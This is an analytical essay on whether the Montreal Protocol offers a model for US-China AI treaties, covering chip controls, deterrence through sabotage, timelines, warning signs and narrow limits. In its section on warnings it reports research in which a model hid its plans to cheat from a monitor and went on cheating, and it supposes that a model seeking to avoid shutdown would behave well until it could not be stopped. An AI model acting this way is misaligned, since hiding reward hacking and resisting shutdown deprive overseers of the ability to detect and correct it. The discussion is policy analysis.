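The US and Chinese governments have both planned for military use of AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to keep their global lead. China's national AI plan of 2017 aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and to share advances between civilian and military users. China's 2019 defence white paper predicts that "intelligent" warfare will arrive soon.

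A military exemption like the one for halon would defeat the purpose of most AI treaties. The halon exemption covered a small, shrinking stock of an old product, but an army or laboratory exempt from a limit on AI training could build the forbidden model, and civilians could use it the next day.

Because AI's military value is relative, neither of two states falls behind if both hold back equally, but it is hard to agree on what "equally" means. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, as in the estimate given earlier. A freeze on both countries' current models would keep China seven months behind for as long as it lasted, so China has a reason to refuse it. The United States has a reason to refuse a common ceiling at today's American level, because China would catch up within about seven months. The ozone negotiators could give developing countries ten extra years to comply because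 nobody's security depended on who used more CFCs.

### Chip controls as strategy

American export controls are meant to preserve the lead. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from "countries of concern" using these chips to train advanced models (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Sellers now also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

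Treaty inspectors would want much of the same information about who is using which chips. But China is unlikely to trust a register that its rival built to hold it back, which may make chip tracking harder to negotiate.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If so, the export controls still give Washington something to bargain with.

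### The case that rivalry rules out restraint

Bessent also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). On this view, a limit would be harmful because the side that obeys it loses its defence and may never catch up with a side that cheats.

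Some research supports keeping a clear lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a 2022 model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A leader with time to spare can be careful. But a lead of about seven months is already a close match, and it makes the race safer only if the leader uses some of that time to work on safety.

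Military rivals have sometimes agreed to restrain themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals, and they let each other's inspectors in to check. The stronger argument against expecting restraint is that states have cheated. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections, and secretly went on developing the weapons until defectors exposed it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, conclude from five such arrangements that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification from the start. Rivals therefore could not rely on trust to limit advanced AI, and whether they could limit it at all would depend on how good the inspections were.

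### Restraint through threats

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivalry can itself produce restraint. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), adapts the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction. The argument runs as follows:

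1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would find both outcomes intolerable.
3. Large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. Hackers can corrupt a training run, and missiles can destroy a data centre.
4. A state that saw a rival getting close would therefore sabotage the project.
5. Each state expects this, so none makes an open bid for superintelligence.

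Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires no treaty and very little trust, and it applies even to a state that would refuse to sign any agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues think it already describes the leading AI powers' situation.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests, because the penalty is so much smaller. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 units to a state, that sabotage would cost it 2, and that s is the chance of being sabotaged in time. The threat deters the state only if

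10 × (1 − s) < 2 × s

which requires s to be above 83 per cent. If the penalty were a nuclear attack costing 1,000 units, a chance of about 1 per cent would be enough. The numbers are invented, but a threat that only sets a project back has to be nearly certain to work. Rivals would also have to act before the project succeeded, whereas nuclear retaliation comes afterwards.

MAIM therefore depends on the same evidence as a treaty, but states would have less of it. Spies would have to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one inside a building they could not enter. If they were wrong, one nuclear power might bomb another's data centre over an ordinary commercial model. A state that feared sabotage could also bury its data centres or spread training over many sites, which would make later inspections harder. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more transparency and inspections to prevent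 misunderstandings. With those added, MAIM looks more like a reason for both sides to want an agreement than an alternative to one.

### A pact against a shared danger

In a June 2026 column carried by the Irish Times, *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, the economics commentator Martin Wolf argued for a pact of "technological disarmament" between the United States and China to make everyone feel more secure. Such a pact is rational if each government fears an uncontrolled AI more than it values winning, as in the assurance game described earlier.

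The US and Chinese governments have both shown some sign that they see the danger. In 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges risks from misuse and from AI that does not do what its developers intend. Safety talks can also be useful to a government that still wants to win the AI race. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials say these talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

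But signing a declaration requires almost no sacrifice. A government that feared the technology more than it feared its rival would probably be slowing its own laboratories, or offering to do so if the other side did the same. Neither government has made that offer.

### Talks up to December 2026

The presidents of the United States and China agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety, and officials held a first dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Just before the Washington summit that month, President Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

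The summit still produced a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent added that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. According to China's account, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but the account describes no specific mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump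 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

Britain wants to go further. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

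- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi also expected to meet. None of the four guardrails sets a cap, so a state could accept them all and keep racing. That makes them easier to agree to, and they could do what the Vienna Convention did for ozone by giving governments a forum before they are ready for limits. Krasodomski (2026) warns in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Trump's opposition to global rules is the obvious obstacle.

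### Whether arms control is the better comparison

Nuclear arms control might seem a better model than the ozone treaty if military rivalry is the main barrier. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is general, digital, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and shows which policies are likely to fail.

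The failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, is directly relevant to the choice between a freeze and a ceiling. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They see no similar understanding yet of what a stable balance in AI would be.

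The three technologies also differ in how much a state needs before more adds little:

| | Civilian value | When more adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Halons and CFCs | High, but people found substitutes | Once an army can protect and maintain its own equipment |
| Nuclear warheads | None | Once a state could retaliate after any attack |
| Frontier AI | Very high | No known point |

Nuclear rivals could accept limits partly because each already had enough warheads to deter the other. If no level of AI capability is enough in this sense, any limit will require the leading state to give up something it wants, and arms control will be harder than it was with warheads. States could still accept a limit if they come to believe that more capable systems are too dangerous for anyone to use.

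Arms control is a better guide than the Montreal Protocol to what the United States and China would need from each other, above all inspections that reveal violations without exposing secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States once rejected a verification method for biological weapons because it might reveal companies' proprietary information, and AI developers would have the same worry. The Montreal Protocol is more useful for dealing with everyone else, since nuclear negotiators never had to get thousands of ordinary businesses to stop using a product they bought every day. Arms control also shows that an AI agreement between rivals could collapse over a dispute unrelated to AI. Russia stopped American nuclear inspections in 2022 and suspended its part in the New START treaty the next year, giving Western support for Ukraine as the main reason.

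## Speed, reversibility and early warning

If rival governments manage to sign an AI agreement, it will probably be weak, and some of its rules will turn out to be wrong. The first ozone treaty was weak too, but governments had years to find and fix its faults. Whether they would have that long with AI depends on which harm they are trying to prevent.

### How slowly the ozone layer changes

CFCs often do no damage for years after they are made. They may stay in a refrigerator or a foam panel for decades, and once they escape they must drift upwards. Air takes about five and a half years on average to travel from the lower atmosphere to the upper stratosphere over the middle latitudes, according to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026).

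The chemicals then disappear very slowly. A gas's atmospheric lifetime is the time it takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting amount once emissions stop, so half of it is gone after 0.69 lifetimes:

CFC-11: 0.69 × 57.5 ≈ 40 years
CFC-12: 0.69 × 102 ≈ 70 years

Because of these delays, the damage kept growing long after the treaty. NOAA dates the largest ozone hole ever observed to 9 September 2000, almost 13 years after governments signed it.

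Slow decay also makes it possible to calculate how long a mistake delays recovery. If a loophole leaves 10 per cent more CFC-11 in the air, the gas takes an extra 57.5 × ln(1.1) ≈ 5.5 years to fall to any given level.

The feedstock exemption described earlier is a real mistake of about this size. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) calculate that ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2066 if factories leak as little feedstock as the parties once assumed, and in 2073 if they leak at today's rate. Feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, but the parties can still correct the mistake. Solomon, who worked on the study, points out that industry could use thousands of other chemicals instead (Winn, 2026, *A regulatory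 loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*).

Ozone may recover sooner than the chlorine figures suggest, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy ozone. This helps explain why the projection WMO cites has ozone outside the polar regions recovering by around 2040. New sources of damage, such as rocket launches, could delay this, though governments have time to deal with rockets too. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025) estimates that 2,040 launches a year would thin the ozone layer by 0.29 per cent on average in 2030, when it would still be about 2 per cent below its level before CFCs.

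### The world without the treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated an atmosphere in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3 per cent a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67 per cent. The ozone holes over the poles lasted all year. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled over the northern middle latitudes.

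Ozone depletion was a slow problem, but left alone it would have had an abrupt stage. Simulated ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere hardly changed until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air had become cold enough for the same cloud reactions that occur over Antarctica.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Most of those people would have been harmed decades after 1987, so the treaty could start slowly and still prevent most of the damage.

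### A warning in the right place

Solomon said on Your Undivided Attention that if the world had to have an ozone hole, Antarctica was a pretty good place for it, because so little lives there. The extreme cold made ozone loss over the pole far worse than anywhere else. Mostly by luck, scientists could therefore see how much damage chlorine could do while the loss over cities was still a few per cent.

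The warning also came late. Guan and colleagues ran a climate model many times to separate human damage to the ozone layer from natural variation, and found that someone with today's satellites could first have detected the damage in 1957, high above the tropics. The main cause was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent in wide use before CFCs. Measuring only the total ozone overhead would not have revealed the loss, because natural variation in the total was at least twice as large throughout the 1950s. In the model, the loss over Antarctica became detectable in 1976, about a decade before anyone reported it.

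People damaged the ozone layer for nearly thirty years without noticing, but governments still had time to act, and to start with a cautious treaty. Solomon recalled that within three years of signing, the companies were ready for much deeper cuts, because the treaty had got their engineers talking to each other.

### Three properties and several kinds of AI harm

Speed, reversibility and feedback are separate properties of a harm, but they are easy to confuse because the ozone problem was fairly favourable on all three. Speed is how long a harm takes to become severe, compared with how long governments need to respond. Reversibility is how fully and how quickly the damage heals after people stop causing it. A harm that develops slowly can still be permanent. Feedback is what people learn from smaller harms before the worst one happens.

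The three main dangers from AI differ on each property, and misuse needs two rows of its own:

| Harm | Speed | Reversibility | Feedback before the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Decades | Heals over decades | Strong, from a severe loss in one empty place |
| Misuse in cyberattacks | Hours to weeks for each attack | Mostly repairable, apart from stolen secrets and deaths | Strong, from many smaller attacks |
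| Misuse in biological attacks | Months to prepare, weeks to spread | Deaths are permanent, and the disease may persist | Weak, since the first success could be the worst |
| Gradual loss of human control | Years to decades | Easy at first, then harder each year | Plentiful but hard to recognise |
| Sudden loss of control | Possibly days to months | Possibly none | Weak, since earlier failures come from less capable models |

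Cyberattacks are the easiest to recover from. Companies restore their systems from backups, repair the flaw and use what they learned to prepare for the next attack. A biological attack doesn't allow this kind of recovery and learning, and if the attackers used an open-weight model, nobody could withdraw it to keep the next group from using it.

Among AI risks, a gradual loss of control is closest in pace to ozone depletion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, people could lose their influence without any system seizing power. A company that replaces its accountants with AI can rehire them the following year, but probably not fifteen years later, when few people have learned the job. CFC-11 decays at the same rate in 2060 as in 1990, whereas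 this kind of harm becomes harder to undo the longer it lasts. Each step also looks like an improvement to whoever takes it, so people may not recognize the overall effect as harm.

act65 fears that the world may get only one attempt at managing the AI race. Nuclear rivals had decades to build hotlines and inspections, whereas AI developers may have only years. The fear seems right for a sudden loss of control but too pessimistic for misuse, where governments face the same kind of attack repeatedly.

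### How much time forecasters expect

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis, but they spent much of that time waiting. After scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, governments took 28 months to sign the treaty, and it came into force 16 months later. That pace is an optimistic estimate for AI, because governments had been discussing ozone since 1982. If they began work on an AI treaty in December 2026 and kept to that pace, they would sign it in April 2029, and it would come into force in August 2030.

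Several forecasters expect extremely capable AI before then. The AI Futures Project says AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). Its forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, November 2026). Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

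Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, which would leave about as long as the ozone negotiators had. But Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI improving AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. That is sooner than governments could sign a treaty on the faster schedule.

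These forecasts don't tell us when a catastrophe would happen, because very capable AI might turn out to be controllable, and people could do great harm by misusing less capable systems. The AI Futures Project's forecast also relies heavily on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company. Still, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most people had expected too little progress, so a planner would be unwise to rely on the late dates. Inspections also limit how quickly states could act, since the Oxford researchers thought states would need five years to develop ways to verify compliance with rules on data centres.

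More time would not help by itself. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines and the need to keep them under control, and governments did almost nothing for more than half a century. The ozone negotiators also made little progress until something alarmed them.

### Whether AI will give a usable warning

A warning event is useful if it comes before the worst harm, people can trace it to its cause, and their response reduces the danger. The ozone hole met all three conditions.

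There are good reasons to expect such warnings from AI. Incidents are already frequent, with 370 in the database for 2025, and some are serious. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The following summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These incidents happened while models were probably still too weak to cause a catastrophe, in the judgement of METR's reviewers. Like the ozone hole over empty Antarctica, they revealed a danger while it could still do relatively little damage.

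But people have to agree on what an incident means. Scientists established the cause of the ozone hole by measuring the air inside it. Deciding between the UN panel's two interpretations of the Hugging Face incident is harder, because nobody can measure whether an agent has goals of its own.

Developers can also remove a warning without removing the danger. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat on tasks, it learned to hide the plans and often went on cheating. Chemical companies could not have hidden the ozone hole from satellites while they continued to sell CFCs.

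The absence of a warning is therefore difficult to interpret. Suppose that a new generation of models is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that safe models never cause alarm. If dangerous models would give a visible warning within a year 90 per cent of the time, a year without one lowers the chance of danger from 50 to 9 per cent. If they would do so only 30 per cent of the time, it lowers the chance to 41 per cent. A capable model that aimed to avoid shutdown would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, so the chance of a warning before a sudden loss of control may be closer to 30 per cent.

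The response could also make matters worse. After the ozone hole appeared, no government concluded that it needed more CFCs than its rivals. But after the 2025 attacks, Anthropic defended its continued development of such models by saying that defenders need the same abilities. Bessent's argument for keeping an American lead follows the same reasoning, so a serious attack with a Chinese model could easily persuade Washington to speed up. An accident in which a developer lost control of its own model would be more likely to encourage restraint, because speeding up would not protect anyone from it. act65 suggests that researchers could deliberately provide some evidence of this danger by demonstrating failures that model operators never intended. Such demonstrations are safer than accidents, though a rival government might suspect that they were staged to slow it down.

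Usable warnings seem likely for cyberattacks and much less likely for biological attacks. For a gradual loss of control, it will be hard to get anyone to treat ordinary business decisions as a warning. For a sudden loss of control, a clear and early accident would be extremely valuable, but it would be risky for governments to wait for one.

### How hard a mistake is to undo

On the podcast, Solomon suggested asking how hard any technology would be to undo if we were making a mistake. She said that lead is forever and CFCs last a long time. Harris replied that people should be much more careful when a problem is far easier to create than to reverse.

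Judged by reversibility, CFCs were a bad mistake, since no one can remove them from the stratosphere. The harm was tolerable because governments stopped production before too much had accumulated. An AI harm that is hard to reverse could also be manageable if it grows in small steps and people stop early. That could be true of handing decisions to AI gradually, but the reasoning doesn't apply to a single system that escapes control.

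Solomon's question also applies to restraint. A government that halts training unnecessarily can lift the halt later, but it cannot bring back patients who died waiting for a cure. Decisions about particular models are often less balanced, because one option is easier to reverse than the other. A developer can still publish a model's weights after keeping them private for a year, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public.

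## Narrower AI limits tested against the same conditions

The Montreal Protocol's 1987 text covered only eight substances, and the companies that made them could go on making thousands of other chemicals, including the replacements. Velasco and colleagues think a clear scope also attracts participants and keeps international bodies from duplicating each other's work. Governments could likewise limit a few uses of AI, or the equipment it needs, and leave most of AI alone.

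A narrow subject doesn't guarantee agreement when the technology has obvious military value, as with weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Governments have been discussing these weapons since May 2014. The talks run on consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others accept. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), India, Israel, Russia and the United States have exploited this rule. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the talks produced a plan to develop rules by 2028 but no firm commitment to limit the weapons.

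The five limits below are also narrow, but they differ a great deal in how many of the ozone conditions they meet.

### Registering chips and very large clusters

Under a register, owners would report where their advanced chips are, who uses them, and when they sell or scrap them, but they wouldn't have to give any up. No international register exists. The United States briefly had a partial national one under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. The order required companies to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 makes some overseas data centres identify their users, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location.

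A register of clusters alone would miss a lot if it started at the 2023 line. A cluster just below that line, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it could complete large training runs quickly:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours
10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Governments would therefore have to register individual chips as well, or set the line for clusters much lower.

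The most serious objection is that rivals could use a list of the largest clusters to choose targets for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Tracking devices also arouse suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. Satellites already reveal most big commercial sites, so the objection to listing clusters is stronger for military ones. But if governments could leave those off the list, they could also hide a forbidden project among them.

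### Pathogen design and gene synthesis

Someone who designed a dangerous virus on a computer would still need its genetic material, and most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Governments could make this screening compulsory and also restrict the AI tools that help design pathogens.

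Screening of synthetic DNA orders is further along than restrictions on AI biological design tools. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain has voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. Most safeguards for the design tools are voluntary. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.

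There is good evidence that today's screening is weak. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. AI makes the problem harder because it can design a protein that may work like a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, and screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work.

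The update shows that suppliers can improve screening quickly once they know about a weakness, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol revised their list. But 3 per cent is a lot to miss when one success could start a pandemic. Laboratories can also buy desktop machines that make DNA, so a rule that covered only mail-order companies would become less useful over time.

### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

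In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to extend the principle to all nuclear states by adopting resolution 80/23, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

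Few of these governments defended letting a machine launch missiles. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control. In 2025 they complained that the resolution ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and Russia said the nuclear states should first discuss the matter among themselves. The resolution also went further than Biden and Xi, who had spoken only of the decision to use the weapons. According to the United Nations record of the vote, it called for human control and oversight of the whole command and communications system.

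Pressure to limit AI's role in nuclear weapons has continued. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that putting AI into nuclear command was "a recipe for catastrophe" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 4 December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called for all such weapons to stay under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear states boycotted the conference that issued this call.

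A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons could leave most of the danger in place, because a human who trusts a false warning can start a war without breaking the ban. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had believed the report and his superiors had ordered a launch, humans would have made every decision. RSIS points out that AI could make this more likely because developers have little real data for training a warning system, operators under pressure may trust its output too much, and faster analysis leaves less time to think.

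### Systems made to produce sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Such images are already illegal in many countries. A newer idea is to ban the AI systems built to make them. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, includes such a ban, with a maximum sentence of five years for possessing, creating or distributing one of these systems.

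The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, already requires its members to outlaw online child abuse material. But it lets them limit the offence to images of existing people, and it doesn't deal with the tools used to make the material. Governments could cover the tools and images of people who don't exist by adding a short protocol to an existing convention, instead of negotiating a new treaty.

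A ban on tools built to produce illegal sexual images would not cover a general image model that produces the same images when users ask. In January 2026 governments in several countries took action after people used xAI's Grok, a general chatbot, to produce sexualised images of women and children. To cover such models, the law would have to require developers to test them and block these images, and that requirement is harder to define than a ban on a tool with no legitimate use. Testing also creates a legal problem, because a tester who gets a model to produce an illegal image has made one. Late in 2025 the British government proposed an exemption for authorised testers.

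### AI research without human direction

The last limit most directly targets superintelligence. If AI systems could improve their successors without waiting for people, progress might become too fast for anyone to check. In 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

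No treaty contains such a rule. California's SB 53 comes closest among the laws described earlier. It requires large developers to give state officials summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their own use of their models, but the requirement doesn't forbid anything.

It is very hard to say when a human is directing research. Suppose that AI agents propose 400 experiments a day and a researcher must approve each one. In an eight-hour day, the researcher has

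8 × 3,600 ÷ 400 = 72 seconds

for each proposal. The research would be under human approval but hardly under human direction. If the rule required only authorisation, an executive could approve a whole year's work with one signature. Governments could instead require a named person to approve every training run above a certain size. Inspectors could check for the approval, but much of the research happens before such a run, in code and small experiments.

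### How the limits score

In the table, 2 means a limit largely meets the condition, 1 means it partly does, and 0 means it does not. The scores for CFCs reflect the situation in 1987, when governments signed the protocol.

| Condition | CFCs | Chip register | Pathogen tools and DNA orders | Nuclear launch | Abuse imagery | AI research by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
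| Clear definition | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Measurable signal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe substitute | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agreement on harm | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Low cost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gain from acting alone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Little strategic value | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Time to correct mistakes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 4 |

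The totals weight all nine conditions equally, though some surely matter more than others, so a one-point difference means nothing. The gap between the last column and the others is more reliable. Even if every 0 in that column became a 1, its total would be 10.

Several of the scores are open to dispute. The limit on pathogens gets 1 for few producers because it covers two very different industries. A fairly small number of companies supply most of the DNA, but university groups all over the world build and publish design tools. It gets 2 for strategic value because nearly every state has renounced biological weapons, and a contagious one could infect the attacker's own people. The secret Soviet programme is a reason to give it 1 instead. A country that acts alone is only partly protected, since a criminal could order DNA from a country that doesn't screen.

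The nuclear limit gets 0 for measurement because no government will let a rival examine the software in its command system. Being unable to measure compliance matters less here than it would for CFCs. A state that lets AI launch its missiles risks an accidental war in which it would be among the first victims, so it has a strong reason to keep the rule even if nobody is watching. The limit gets 2 for acting alone for the same reason. It gets only 1 for strategic value, since a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want a system that can retaliate without them.

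AI-generated child abuse imagery scores 0 on the few-producers condition because anyone with a good graphics card can modify an open-weight image model. Here, too, the low score is a limited problem, because each prosecution protects some children even if other producers continue. The law can therefore help without reaching nearly every producer, which a ban on superintelligence would have to do.

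AI research scores 2 for few producers, but only at the frontier, where few companies have enough compute. It scores 1 for a substitute because researchers who direct AI closely can do similar work, but more slowly, and speed is most of what a developer wants from automation. A company or country that slowed down alone could lose its lead in months and would struggle to prove that it had slowed down.

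### Why the easier limits do less about superintelligence

The limits that best fit the conditions behind the Montreal Protocol's success would do the least to prevent superintelligence. A developer could obey the rules on DNA, nuclear launch and abuse imagery and still train the most capable model in the world. Those rules are easy to accept because few people have a legitimate use for what they forbid. Limits on capability would be harder to accept because governments and companies badly want more capable AI, which is why they are racing to build it.

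The easier limits still matter, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. But each limit would remove only part of the danger. Compulsory screening could remove a good part of the risk from amateurs who need to order DNA, but much less of the risk from a state laboratory. A promise about launch decisions would remove only one of several ways AI could help start a nuclear war.

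The chip register might be an exception, because it has one of the highest totals and also bears on superintelligence. Any cap on training would need to know where the chips are. But the register scores well largely because it limits nothing. It corresponds to the ozone treaty's yearly reports, without the cuts. If governments used it to enforce a cap on the largest training runs, four of its scores would change:

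| Condition | Register only | Register with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Safe substitute | 2 | 0 |
| Low cost | 2 | 1 |
| Gain from acting alone | 1 | 0 |
| Little strategic value | 1 | 0 |
| Total for all nine conditions | 13 | 8 |

The cap would still do better than the rule about AI research, because governments can count chips. The register is only a partial exception, because it would make a later limit on superintelligence easier to enforce but wouldn't make states more willing to accept one.

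The register would still be worth having on its own. Two governments that disagree about superintelligence could both want to know about smuggling or a rival's sudden build-up. Poorer countries could get something in return for taking part. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help their members with peaceful uses of the technology. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors for countries with little computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Access to such a pool could depend on joining the register.

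### The call for AI red lines

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, according to the organisers' page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, but its examples include some form of every limit above except the chip register, presumably because a register doesn't prohibit anything.

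The organisers' plan was more modest than their demand, because even if it had succeeded, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026. They suggested that governments endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February and define them at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them.

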